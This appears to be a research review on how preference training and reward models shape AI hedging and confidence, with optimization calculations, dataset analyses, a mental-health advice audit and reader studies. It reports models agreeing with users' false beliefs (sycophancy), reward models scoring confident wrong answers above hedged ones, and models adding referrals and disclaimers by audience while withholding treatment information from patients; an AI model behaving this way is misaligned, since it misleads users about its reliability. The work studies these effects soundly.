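The leading Skywork reward model reversed only 6.3% of its correct verdicts here, although it had one of the largest penalties in Fein and colleagues' tests. Both results can hold because open-ended responses differ in many ways, so a change in tone rarely outweighs everything else, while in a one-line answer the hedge makes up most of the text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* also made responses more or less assertive, which doesn't always involve adding a hedge. It discarded rewritten pairs when Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human ranking, which may have removed some of the cases most likely to mislead other judges.

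A smaller test suggests that the bias extends beyond factual questions. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models assessed hedged and confident versions of job interviews with the same technical content. Llama 70B credited 7 of the 11 confident candidates with at least a basic technical understanding, but only 2 of the 11 hedging ones. With so few interviews, the size of the difference is very uncertain.

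### How a small bias grows

The first section used a 60% preference to show that optimization can magnify a slight preference for plain text. The full calculation follows.

Suppose a model can word the same answer in only two ways, plain or hedged, and its hedged version has probability *p*. Before training, that probability is *p*₀. With β again as the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the quantity to maximise is

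$$p\,r_{\text{hedged}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{plain}} - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]$$

The first two terms are the average reward. The bracket, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the distance from the starting model and is zero when *p* = *p*₀. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives

$$r_{\text{hedged}} - r_{\text{plain}} = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

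and rearranging gives the odds of hedging after training:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\;e^{-(r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{hedged}})/\beta}$$

If raters choose the plain version 55 times in 100, the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. That split is close to what Zhou and colleagues found, if their 9% difference between plain and hedged text means nine percentage points. With β at 0.1, the exponent is about −2, so training divides the odds of hedging by about 7.4. A model that hedged 20% of its answers (odds of 0.25) would then hedge about 3% of them (odds of about 0.034).

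The result depends heavily on both numbers. The table shows how often a model that began by hedging 20% of its answers would hedge at the optimum:

| Raters choose the plain version | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 17.6% | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| 55% of the time | 14.3% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 60% of the time | 10.0% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Leng and colleagues used weights of 0.05 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for Llama-3-8B, so 0.1 isn't an extreme choice.

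These figures are idealized because real training seldom reaches the optimum. The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly and that a hedge always lowers the reward by the same amount, whatever the question or the rest of the answer. If raters favour hedges on some topics and plain statements on others, a single average doesn't show either effect. The results of Fein and colleagues suggest that the reward model may also exaggerate the raters' preference, in which case training would remove hedges even faster.

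*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general account and applies it to models that agree with users' false beliefs. It treats optimization as shifting weight towards those of the starting model's answers that earn high rewards. A trait becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the answers that gain weight. Under weak optimization, this depends on whether answers with the trait earn a higher average reward than answers without it, but under strong optimization the highest-scoring answers count for much more. Hedging could therefore survive, or even increase, if the few highest-scoring answers contained hedges, even though hedged answers scored worse on average.

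The same account applies to best-of-*N* selection, in which a developer samples *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the two-version example, the developer keeps a hedged answer only if all *N* samples are hedged, which happens with probability 0.2ᴺ. Hedging therefore falls from 20% to 4% with two samples and to 0.8% with three. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because even a tiny advantage determines which of the otherwise equal answers the developer keeps.

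The same reasoning applies to rater bias from any source. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies it to bias from shifts in the raters' own state, which could also enter the reward model and grow during optimization.

### Hedges on correct answers

Raters have a good reason to dislike some hedges. A person who knows that the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott may reasonably prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", since the doubt adds nothing useful. Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking also places a direct right answer above a hedged one. If most answers in a dataset are right, fair raters would choose plain answers more often than hedged ones, so the small overall preference that Zhou and colleagues found doesn't by itself show that raters are making a mistake.

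Whether this preference does any harm depends on what happens when the answer is wrong. Suppose removing a hedge raises the reward of a right answer by *a* and lowers the reward of a wrong one by *b*. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the average change in reward is

$$qa - (1-q)b$$

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the model does better by hedging whenever its answer is more likely to be wrong than right. It sometimes loses reward for hedging a right answer, but it gains more from hedging the wrong ones. A penalty for needless doubt is therefore compatible with useful hedges, and it discourages a model from hedging everything.

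Missed errors make *b* smaller, because raters who don't notice that an answer is wrong have no reason to prefer the hedged version. If *b* falls to a quarter of *a*, hedging raises the expected score only when the answer has less than a 20% chance of being right. Hosking and colleagues found that people miss more errors in assertive text, which suggests that this could happen even with careful raters. If a reward model scores direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones, *b* is negative, and removing the hedge always raises the expected score. Nearly all the results in Fein and colleagues' tests showed this preference for direct wrong answers.

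Even perfect raters wouldn't guarantee a good reward model. Suppose that 70% of answers are right, and raters always choose the plain version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. A reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can learn only that raters prefer the plain version 70% of the time. It therefore scores the plain version of every answer higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. With β at 0.1, fully optimizing a model that hedged 20% of its answers would remove almost all the hedges, even from wrong answers, where every rater had preferred them.

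## When raters reward caution and when they reward confidence

In the public datasets that Zhou and colleagues studied, raters chose hedged texts slightly less than half the time. That average could combine a preference for caution on some questions with a preference for confidence on others. If so, preference training can teach a model to hedge based on a question's subject, regardless of how likely its answer is to be right.

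### Finding what separates two answers

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets for what distinguishes the answers people choose, without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair of answers. They then trained a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. A feature is a way paired answers often differ, such as one having bullet points and the other not.

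A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these labels correlate with its values. Finally, they estimate how the feature relates to people's choices:

$$P(\text{rater chooses A}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here *z* is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Including ℓ keeps a general preference for long answers from distorting the result.

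Movva and colleagues report each effect as the difference in answer A's win rate between pairs where A has more of the feature and pairs where B does. An effect of −14 points means that, in otherwise even pairs, the answer with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and the other answer wins about 57%.

A dataset can only show raters' preferences about features that differ between the answers in a pair. In PRISM, for example, the answers come from 21 language models and often differ in whether they engage with the question at all. The answers in Community Alignment come from one model prompted for diverse values, and they differ more in content.

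### Opposite preferences in different datasets

The table shows the features closest to caution or confidence. The last column is the share of pairs in which the feature appears.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
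| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 | 12% |
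| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of direct statements | +3 | 12% |

The raters for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data, penalised evasive answers as much as answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. They seem to have wanted direct answers to acceptable questions and refusals of unacceptable ones. But Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid all uncertainty.

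LMArena is a public website where users vote between two models' answers. The penalty for refusals (−31) was the largest effect in that dataset, but in the clearest examples, one model correctly refused a sexual or otherwise harmful request and users overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. The penalty therefore reflects what some users wanted to read more than how they judged expressions of doubt. The −21 for noncommittal framing is closer to a measure of hedging, though this feature also covers disclaimers and hypotheticals.

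PRISM's researchers encouraged raters to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The raters disliked both definitive opinions and refusals to give an opinion, and preferred answers that engaged with the subject in a neutral tone (+9). Noting that people disagree about abortion doesn't express doubt about a fact, so this kind of caution can't track accuracy.

The Reddit data consist of votes on comments written by people, not language models, and include a pair only if the winning comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. Unqualified answers did better in the Reddit data, while in Community Alignment it made little difference whether an answer depended on the person's circumstances. One Community Alignment rater, comparing answers about the language level needed for a job, liked one that distinguished ordinary jobs from senior ones, because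 a rival answer was too strict. That qualification made the answer more accurate but didn't express how confident the model was.

Each dataset has its own features, so some of these contrasts could come from comparing different features. Movva and colleagues therefore had a language model look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Some preferences still reversed between datasets. For example, flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

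### Doubt, deflection and missing facts

These results are weaker evidence about hedges than the feature names suggest. The HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with deflection. When the researchers repeated the analysis of that dataset with a different embedding model, the closest match to one of its evasion features was deflecting a question "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge". "I think it's Nouakchott" answers the question directly, so it might barely register on such a feature. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, has one feature that mixes hedging with refusing and another for tentative language alone. The mixed feature counts against an answer, but the tentative language feature has a slightly positive estimate of +3. That estimate may be noise, because only 7 of the dataset's 16 features reliably predicted choices, but it gives no sign that raters disliked the hedges themselves.

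Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness might dominate raters' choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore can't show whether raters mark down a hedge less when the answer is wrong.

The effects are also correlations, and the features leave much unexplained in HH-RLHF, where they achieved only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance, compared with 93% on LMArena. Still, a reward model can learn a correlation whatever its cause. One small reward model trained on the LMArena votes got only 8.9% of the safety questions in a standard test right, while guessing would get 25%. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the refusal feature most strongly raised its score to 46.2%.

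### Raters who disagree about refusals

Raters also disagree with one another about the same pair of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. It counted a pair as divided if raters chose different answers and at least one had a strong preference. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

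The researchers classified the causes of disagreement in samples of pairs that divided raters, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length and format were among the most common. In MultiPref, 16% of the disagreements involved whether to comply with a request that raised safety concerns, such as how to physically discipline a pet, and 20% involved two answers that both declined or challenged the question, but in different ways. Neither type appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample, so their frequency depends heavily on the prompts.

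Reward models largely fail to reflect these disagreements among raters. When HelpSteer2's raters agreed about a pair of answers, a reward model trained on their combined scores rated the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart on a five-point scale. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was still 1.34 points. Training on such rewards therefore pushes a language model toward one side's preference nearly as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

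Taking a majority vote among raters can also enlarge a small majority. If 60% of people prefer plain text to hedged text, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will prefer it 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, using the majority vote raises the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.77. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, full optimization would divide the odds of hedging by about 2,100 instead of 58.

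Some raters' choices may not reflect a settled preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how consistently people rate related items in PRISM and in a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This result is about harm rather than hedging, but raters who are unsure how much caution they want could be just as inconsistent.

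### How a hedge can come to indicate the topic

A simple invented case shows what topic-dependent tastes could do to the meaning of a hedge. Suppose raters reward hedges on medical questions and punish them on trivia, whether or not the answer is right. The model gets 90% of medical questions right and 60% of trivia questions. After training, it hedges 80% of its medical answers and 10% of its trivia answers, but it chooses which ones at random. With 100 questions on each topic, the results are:

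| Topic | Hedged answers | Right | Plain answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Trivia | 10 | 6 (60%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Both | 90 | 78 (87%) | 110 | 72 (65%) |

Across all topics, this model's hedged answers are right more often than its plain ones, contrary to what readers would expect. The AUROC is 0.36, below the chance level of 0.5. Within each topic, however, hedged and plain answers are equally accurate, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A hedge from this model indicates that the question is probably medical, but the person who asked already knows the topic, so the hedge doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right.

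The level of confidence is also wrong. If readers take a hedge to mean 50% and a plain statement to mean 90%, they underestimate the accuracy of the hedged answers by 37 percentage points and overestimate that of the plain ones by 25. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30.

Even weak preferences among raters could produce this. Suppose the model initially hedges 35% of its answers on each topic, and raters choose the hedged version 55% of the time on medicine and the confident version 55% of the time on trivia. With β at 0.1, the formula from the previous section gives hedging rates of about 80% on medicine and 7% on trivia.

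The difference between the two pooled accuracies depends on the mix of topics. If *w* is the share of medical questions among answers of each kind, and *a* is the accuracy on each topic, then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{hedged}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{plain}} = (w_{\text{hedged}} - w_{\text{plain}})(a_{\text{medicine}} - a_{\text{trivia}})$$

In the example, medicine makes up 89% of hedged answers and 18% of plain ones. With a 30-point difference in accuracy between the topics, the accuracy of hedged and plain answers differs by 0.71 × 0.30, or 21 percentage points. Which group is more accurate depends on which topic the model answers better. If it got 60% of medical questions and 90% of trivia questions right, but hedged as before, hedged answers would be right 63% of the time and plain ones 85%. The AUROC would be 0.64, and the hedges would seem to track accuracy, but they wouldn't help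 a reader tell which medical answers to doubt.

A test that pools subjects can overstate or understate how well hedges track accuracy. Zhou and colleagues (2023) pooled exam questions on many subjects and found an AUROC of about 0.60. Some of that modest success could come from models hedging more on subjects where they were less accurate. Such hedges would be useful to someone who doesn't know the model's weak subjects, but they wouldn't help her choose between two answers on the same subject.

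In the example, raters ignore correctness entirely, which is unrealistic for questions they can check. Movva and colleagues' results support the idea that preferences vary with context, but they don't show that the same raters reward hedges on medical facts and punish them on trivia.

### Advice to see a professional

Deployed models vary their caution with the person asking. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models from eight developers for advice on 19 mental health cases. They wrote each case as a clinician describing a patient, as a caregiver describing a loved one, and as a person describing their own symptoms. For depression, the clinician's version reads like a medical note and names the disorder, while the patient's version is an informal message from someone who has felt "really depressed for like 4 months". Each version came with five questions,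 one open and four about particular kinds of treatment. They ran every prompt three times and collected 35,055 answers.

The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients and 66% of answers to clinicians. These are the rates for some of the models:

| Model | To clinicians | To caregivers | To patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 86% | 86% |
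| Claude Fable 5 | 43% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54% | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.6 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 94% | 94% |

Statements that the model isn't a doctor, or isn't qualified to give medical advice, were much rarer, appearing in 14% of answers to caregivers and patients and 6% of answers to clinicians. Qwen 3.5 Plus included one in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in less than 2% of theirs.

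Advice that appears in 95% of a model's answers to patients gives them almost no extra reason to doubt any particular answer. Suppose 10% of the answers are wrong. Even if every wrong answer contained the advice, only 10.5% (0.10/0.95) of the answers containing it would be wrong.

The advice itself also varied with the audience. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what they would recommend, the models mentioned it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. In a separate test, 29 of the models rated possible treatments from −3 to +3. Twenty of them had never recommended the drug to patients in response to the open question, yet they gave it an average rating of +2.2 for patients and +2.0 for clinicians, so the omission doesn't seem to reflect a lower rating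 of the treatment. When asked specifically about medication, the models mentioned the drug in 79% of answers to patients.

The models' wording differed in the same way when they mentioned antipsychotics for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Clinicians might get a dose range and a statement about the evidence, while patients might read that "sometimes doctors add a low-dose antipsychotic". The models gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians and in 4 of 82 mentions to caregivers and patients.

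However, the prompts also differed in how often they named the diagnosis. The clinician's version named it in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, the caregiver's in six and the patient's in seven. A model that has to infer the disorder has more chances to be wrong, so some of the extra caution may be justified. The rates are also approximate. GPT-5.6 Luna, which labelled the answers, found advice to consult a professional in 85% of a test sample, while human coders found it in 74%. The coders agreed with each other on only 77% of answers.

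The audit only partly tests the invented case. It has no answer key, so we can't tell whether cautious answers were right more often than others. It also doesn't compare models before and after preference training, so raters' preferences are only one possible reason for the pattern.

### Caution about stakes

There is a good defence of the models' behaviour. "Consult a professional" is a disclaimer, not a hedge, and whether it is good advice depends on what an error would cost as well as how likely one is. Let *q* be the probability that an answer is right, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong one and *c* the cost of checking. If the reader would notice a share *d* of errors without help, and checking catches the rest, it is worth checking when

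$$(1-q)(1-d)L > c$$

Suppose a trivia answer has a 60% chance of being right, trusting a wrong answer means a loss of 1, and checking means a loss of 0.5. A reader who can't spot errors expects to lose 0.4 by trusting the answer, so checking isn't worthwhile. For a medical answer with a 90% chance of being right, an error might mean a loss of 100 and a visit to a doctor a loss of 5. A patient who can't spot errors expects to lose 10 by trusting the answer, so the patient should check. A clinician who would notice 80% of errors expects to lose only 2, so she doesn't need to check.

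A model that followed this rule perfectly would add caution on the more accurate topic and none on the less accurate one, as in the invented case. It would also add more caution for patients than for clinicians, as in the audit. Its disclaimers would therefore be a poor guide to which answers are right.

The defence works for disclaimers but not for words such as "possibly" and "I think", which readers take as statements about probability. If a model writes "might" because a subject is sensitive, as in "this drug might help", a patient can't tell this caution from real doubt about the drug. Doctors who soften bad news with "possibly" create the same confusion. A model can avoid it by stating a well-established fact plainly and then adding that a doctor should decide whether the treatment suits the patient.

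### Graders who know the facts

Raters who can judge correctness could reward a hedge on a doubtful claim and penalise it on a settled one. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, comes closer to this kind of rating than ordinary preference data does. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote a separate rubric, or list of scoring criteria, for each conversation. Hedging is one of the benchmark's seven themes.

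Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, used rubrics of this type as a training reward. A language model wrote criteria for new medical conversations, using HealthBench's rubrics as examples. A judge model then checked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the sum of their weights:

$$R = \sum_j w_j \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the answer meets criterion } j]$$

A criterion can have a negative weight, for example if it describes a misleading claim. Because each conversation has its own criteria, the same hedge could gain points in one and lose them in another.

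Training on 28,000 conversations raised a small Qwen model's hedging score from 12.2 to 43.8 on HealthBench-Hard, the hardest subset of HealthBench. GPT-4.1, a much stronger general model, scored 12.3. But the trained model also improved on every other theme, and its accuracy score rose from 24.1 to 38.1. Some of the gain in its hedging score may therefore come from generally better medical answers. The results also don't show whether the model hedges more on wrong claims than on right ones.

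Other rubrics score doubt directly against correctness. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reprint one from UltraFeedback, a method for producing preference data with a language model as the judge. Developers have used similar methods to train open models such as Zephyr and Tülu 3. The judge gives each answer an honesty score from 1 to 5 and treats a plain statement as confident. For answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, the scores are:

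| Answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident or plain | 5 | 1 |
| Hedged | 4 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 3 | 3 |

This is the order that Fein and colleagues recommend for reward models, yet a model that tries to maximise its expected score has no reason to hedge. If its answer has a probability *q* of being right, it can expect these scores:

$$\text{confident: } 1 + 4q \qquad \text{hedged: } 2 + 2q \qquad \text{"I don't know": } 3$$

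The three answers have the same expected score at *q* = 0.5. The confident answer scores best when *q* is higher and "I don't know" scores best when it is lower, with the hedged answer second in both cases. At *q* = 0.6, for example, the expected scores are 3.4 for the confident answer, 3.2 for the hedged one and 3 for "I don't know".

Raising the score for a hedged wrong answer from 2 to 2.5 would fix this. Hedging would then have the highest expected score whenever *q* was between one third and three fifths, so each of the three kinds of answer would be the best choice at a different level of confidence.

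Honesty is only one of four scores, alongside instruction following, truthfulness and helpfulness, and the other three could change which answer wins. The rubric also gives partial credit to answers with minor errors and full marks to an answer that identifies exactly which part is doubtful. A precise hedge about one claim can therefore do better than the table suggests.

The scores are also limited by the judge's knowledge. The judge's prompt contains the question and the response but not the correct answer, so the judge compares the response's confidence with its own assessment of whether the response is correct. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model, it gives a confident error full marks.

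Some scoring systems ignore correctness. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (Zolfaghari, 2026) scored answers to parents' questions from 0 to 15 by searching for set phrases. An answer gets five points for a referral, five for avoiding firm diagnoses and specific doses, and up to three for phrases such as "I am not a doctor", which Zolfaghari calls hedging although they are disclaimers. An answer with bad advice can therefore score 13, while a correct answer with a firm diagnosis and an appropriate dose loses five points.

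Zolfaghari used this score to compare models, not to train them. As a training reward, it would recreate the conditions of the invented case by encouraging caution on every medical question, regardless of the chance of error.

### The developers' written rules

Developers also set out in writing how cautious their models should be. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which includes being calibrated among its standards of honesty, alongside being truthful and transparent. It also treats being "too unhelpful or overly cautious" as a risk just as real as being harmful or dishonest. Together, these principles favour hedges that reflect real doubt and discourage needless ones.

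OpenAI's equivalent, the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), recommends expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, along with avoiding the mistakes and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. This reason for hedging depends on how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is.

The Spec's rules also differ in rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the easiest level to override. The rule to give information without "regulated advice", which includes medical advice, is at the stronger developer level. That ranking would favour referrals on medical questions even when the model has little doubt about the facts. A later update to the Spec, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*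 (2026).

Written rules can correct raters' tastes only if the people or models applying them can tell which caveats are needless. To judge the hedge in "I think it's Nouakchott", a grader has to know the capital of Mauritania and how sure the model was. Even a right answer should be hedged if the model would have given it only half the time, but a grader who sees a single answer can't tell how often the model would give it.

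## Experiments on how readers use the markers

Training can remove hedges or tie them to certain topics, and whether this matters depends on how readers use the wording. Researchers have measured trust, reliance and the accuracy of people's final decisions. Trust is what people report about a system, such as whether they would like to use it again. Reliance is acting on an answer without checking it. A hedge could lower reliance without improving anyone's decisions, for example if it made readers equally suspicious of right and wrong answers.

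### A trivia game with an unreliable assistant

Zhou and colleagues asked people to play a trivia game with an AI agent named Marvin. Each question was about the capital of a country, such as Palau. The researchers took the hardest questions from a trivia website so that players would have little except Marvin's wording to judge by. For each question, a player could rely on Marvin or decide to look the answer up later.

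In the first version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening words of a response, such as "I think it's…". They relied on responses that opened with confidence phrases nearly 90% of the time, on plain statements about as often, and on hedged responses about 10% of the time. They differed widely on phrases of intermediate strength. The result for plain statements matters most, because models rarely use markers unprompted. The gap of 80 percentage points between confident and hedged responses is probably close to an upper limit, since people had only the opening words to judge by.

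Three new groups of 25 then played 50 rounds each, with complete answers and feedback after every decision. The scoring was as follows:

| Decision | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on Marvin | +1 | −1 |
| Look it up | 0 | 0 |

Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on them would end with zero points, the same as a player who never did. Relying on an answer gains points on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

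In the calibrated version, every confident answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong. Players relied on 94% of the confident answers and 7% of the hedged ones in the first 20 rounds, and on 99% and 1% after that. Five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong in the overconfident version, and five were hedged but right in the underconfident version. The last 30 rounds of both versions were calibrated.

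| Version | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

Players in the calibrated version made good decisions 97% of the time over all 50 rounds.

The scores for the first 20 rounds are a poor measure of the harm from overconfidence, because a player who always followed the wording would have made exactly five bad decisions in either miscalibrated version, for a score of 75%. The last 30 rounds are more informative, because following the wording would have given a perfect score. Players who had seen the confident errors still made bad decisions 14% of the time. They also relied on 9% of hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with about 3% in the calibrated version. If these rates held in the last 30 rounds and half of the answers in those rounds were right, the players looked up about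 one in five confident answers that they could safely have accepted.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people form a view of a model early and have more trouble correcting it after overconfidence than after underconfidence. They note that Dhuliawala and colleagues found similar lasting effects with numerical confidence. But the two versions also gave players different reasons to stop relying on the wording. In the overconfident version, relying on it was still the best strategy because two-thirds of the early confident answers were right, but players lost points on the others. In the underconfident version, confident answers were always right. Players could still miss out on a point by looking up a right answer, but that may be easier to forgive than losing one.

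The groups were also small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't taking the task seriously. This may have removed some people who were taking it seriously but paid little attention to the markers.

### The same task in other languages

The 90% figure doesn't hold for every group of readers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave a similar task to bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language, again with only the opening words of a response. The table shows how often participants relied on confidence phrases, and how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used such phrases on exam questions in the same language. The last column is the product of these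 two rates, which Rathi and colleagues call "overreliance risk".

| Language | Reliance on confidence phrases | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers, in line with a well-documented habit among Japanese speakers. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so the frequent hedging may not have protected them. This is plausibly because readers discount a phrase they see all the time. If so, making a model hedge much more often in English might weaken the effect of each hedge.

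The overreliance risk is a calculation, since nobody in the experiment saw a complete answer. It combines reliance measured on trivia questions with errors on exam questions, and it assumes that people would rely on right and wrong confident answers equally often. It covers only answers with a confidence phrase, so it isn't the overall risk of using GPT-4o in Japanese.

### Hedges on medical answers

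In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured trust, reliance and decisions together in a larger experiment. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer. One group had no AI system. The others saw responses collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, four right and four wrong. Everyone could use any other source.

One of the three groups with AI saw the responses without hedges. For the other two, the researchers added hedges to a randomly chosen half of the responses. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The rest of the text was identical.

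| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that it is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Used an internet search | 19% | 27% | 23% | 93% |
| Final answer was right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

First-person hedges made people less eager to use the system and less likely to agree with it, but raised the accuracy of their final answers by nine percentage points. These differences were statistically significant, while people's trust in the system hardly changed. A company that judged hedges only by whether users wanted to come back would therefore have a reason to remove the version that helped users most.

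The impersonal hedges had smaller effects on agreement and final answers, and neither effect was significant. But the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak, because the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly on either outcome. When Kim and colleagues compared individual answers within each group, hedging lowered agreement more in the impersonal group. Agreement there was 85% with unhedged answers and 71% with hedged ones, a significant difference. In the first-person group, it was 80% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

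People without any AI did best, and they spent less time on each question. They did better partly because the AI in the study was wrong half the time, which made it little help on yes-or-no questions. People with the AI also searched the internet less. Without it, people based 93% of their answers at least partly on an internet search, compared with 19% when they saw unhedged AI responses. Adding hedges reversed only a small part of that drop.

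### Whether hedges help readers tell right from wrong

If hedges only lowered reliance across the board, people would agree less often with right and wrong answers alike. The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough check. Let *A* be the share of final answers that agreed with the AI and *C* the share that were right. With equal numbers of right and wrong yes-or-no responses,

$$\text{agreement with right responses} = A + C - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

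$$\text{agreement with wrong responses} = A - C + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Without hedges, people agreed with about 95% of the right responses and 67% of the wrong ones. The figures were about 98% and 52% with first-person hedges, and 96% and 60% with impersonal hedges. These percentages are approximate because they are estimates from a statistical model, not raw averages. Nearly all of the fall in agreement seems to have been on wrong responses, as it should be with a useful warning.

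The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so readers couldn't have used them to tell which responses were wrong. More likely, a hedge prompted some people to check, and checking exposed errors. The rise in internet searches fits this explanation, although it wasn't statistically significant. A hedge can apparently help even when it doesn't track accuracy, if the reader has a good way to check and is willing to use it.

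*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject correct answers more often.

Readers who don't check an answer have to judge its accuracy from the text alone, and the text helps them little. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities.

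With the models' default explanations, readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same answers, so the explanations left out much of the information about likely errors that the models' probabilities contained. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers selected questions to cover a wide range of internal confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM 2 only 50%, so a reader used to easier questions would guess too high.

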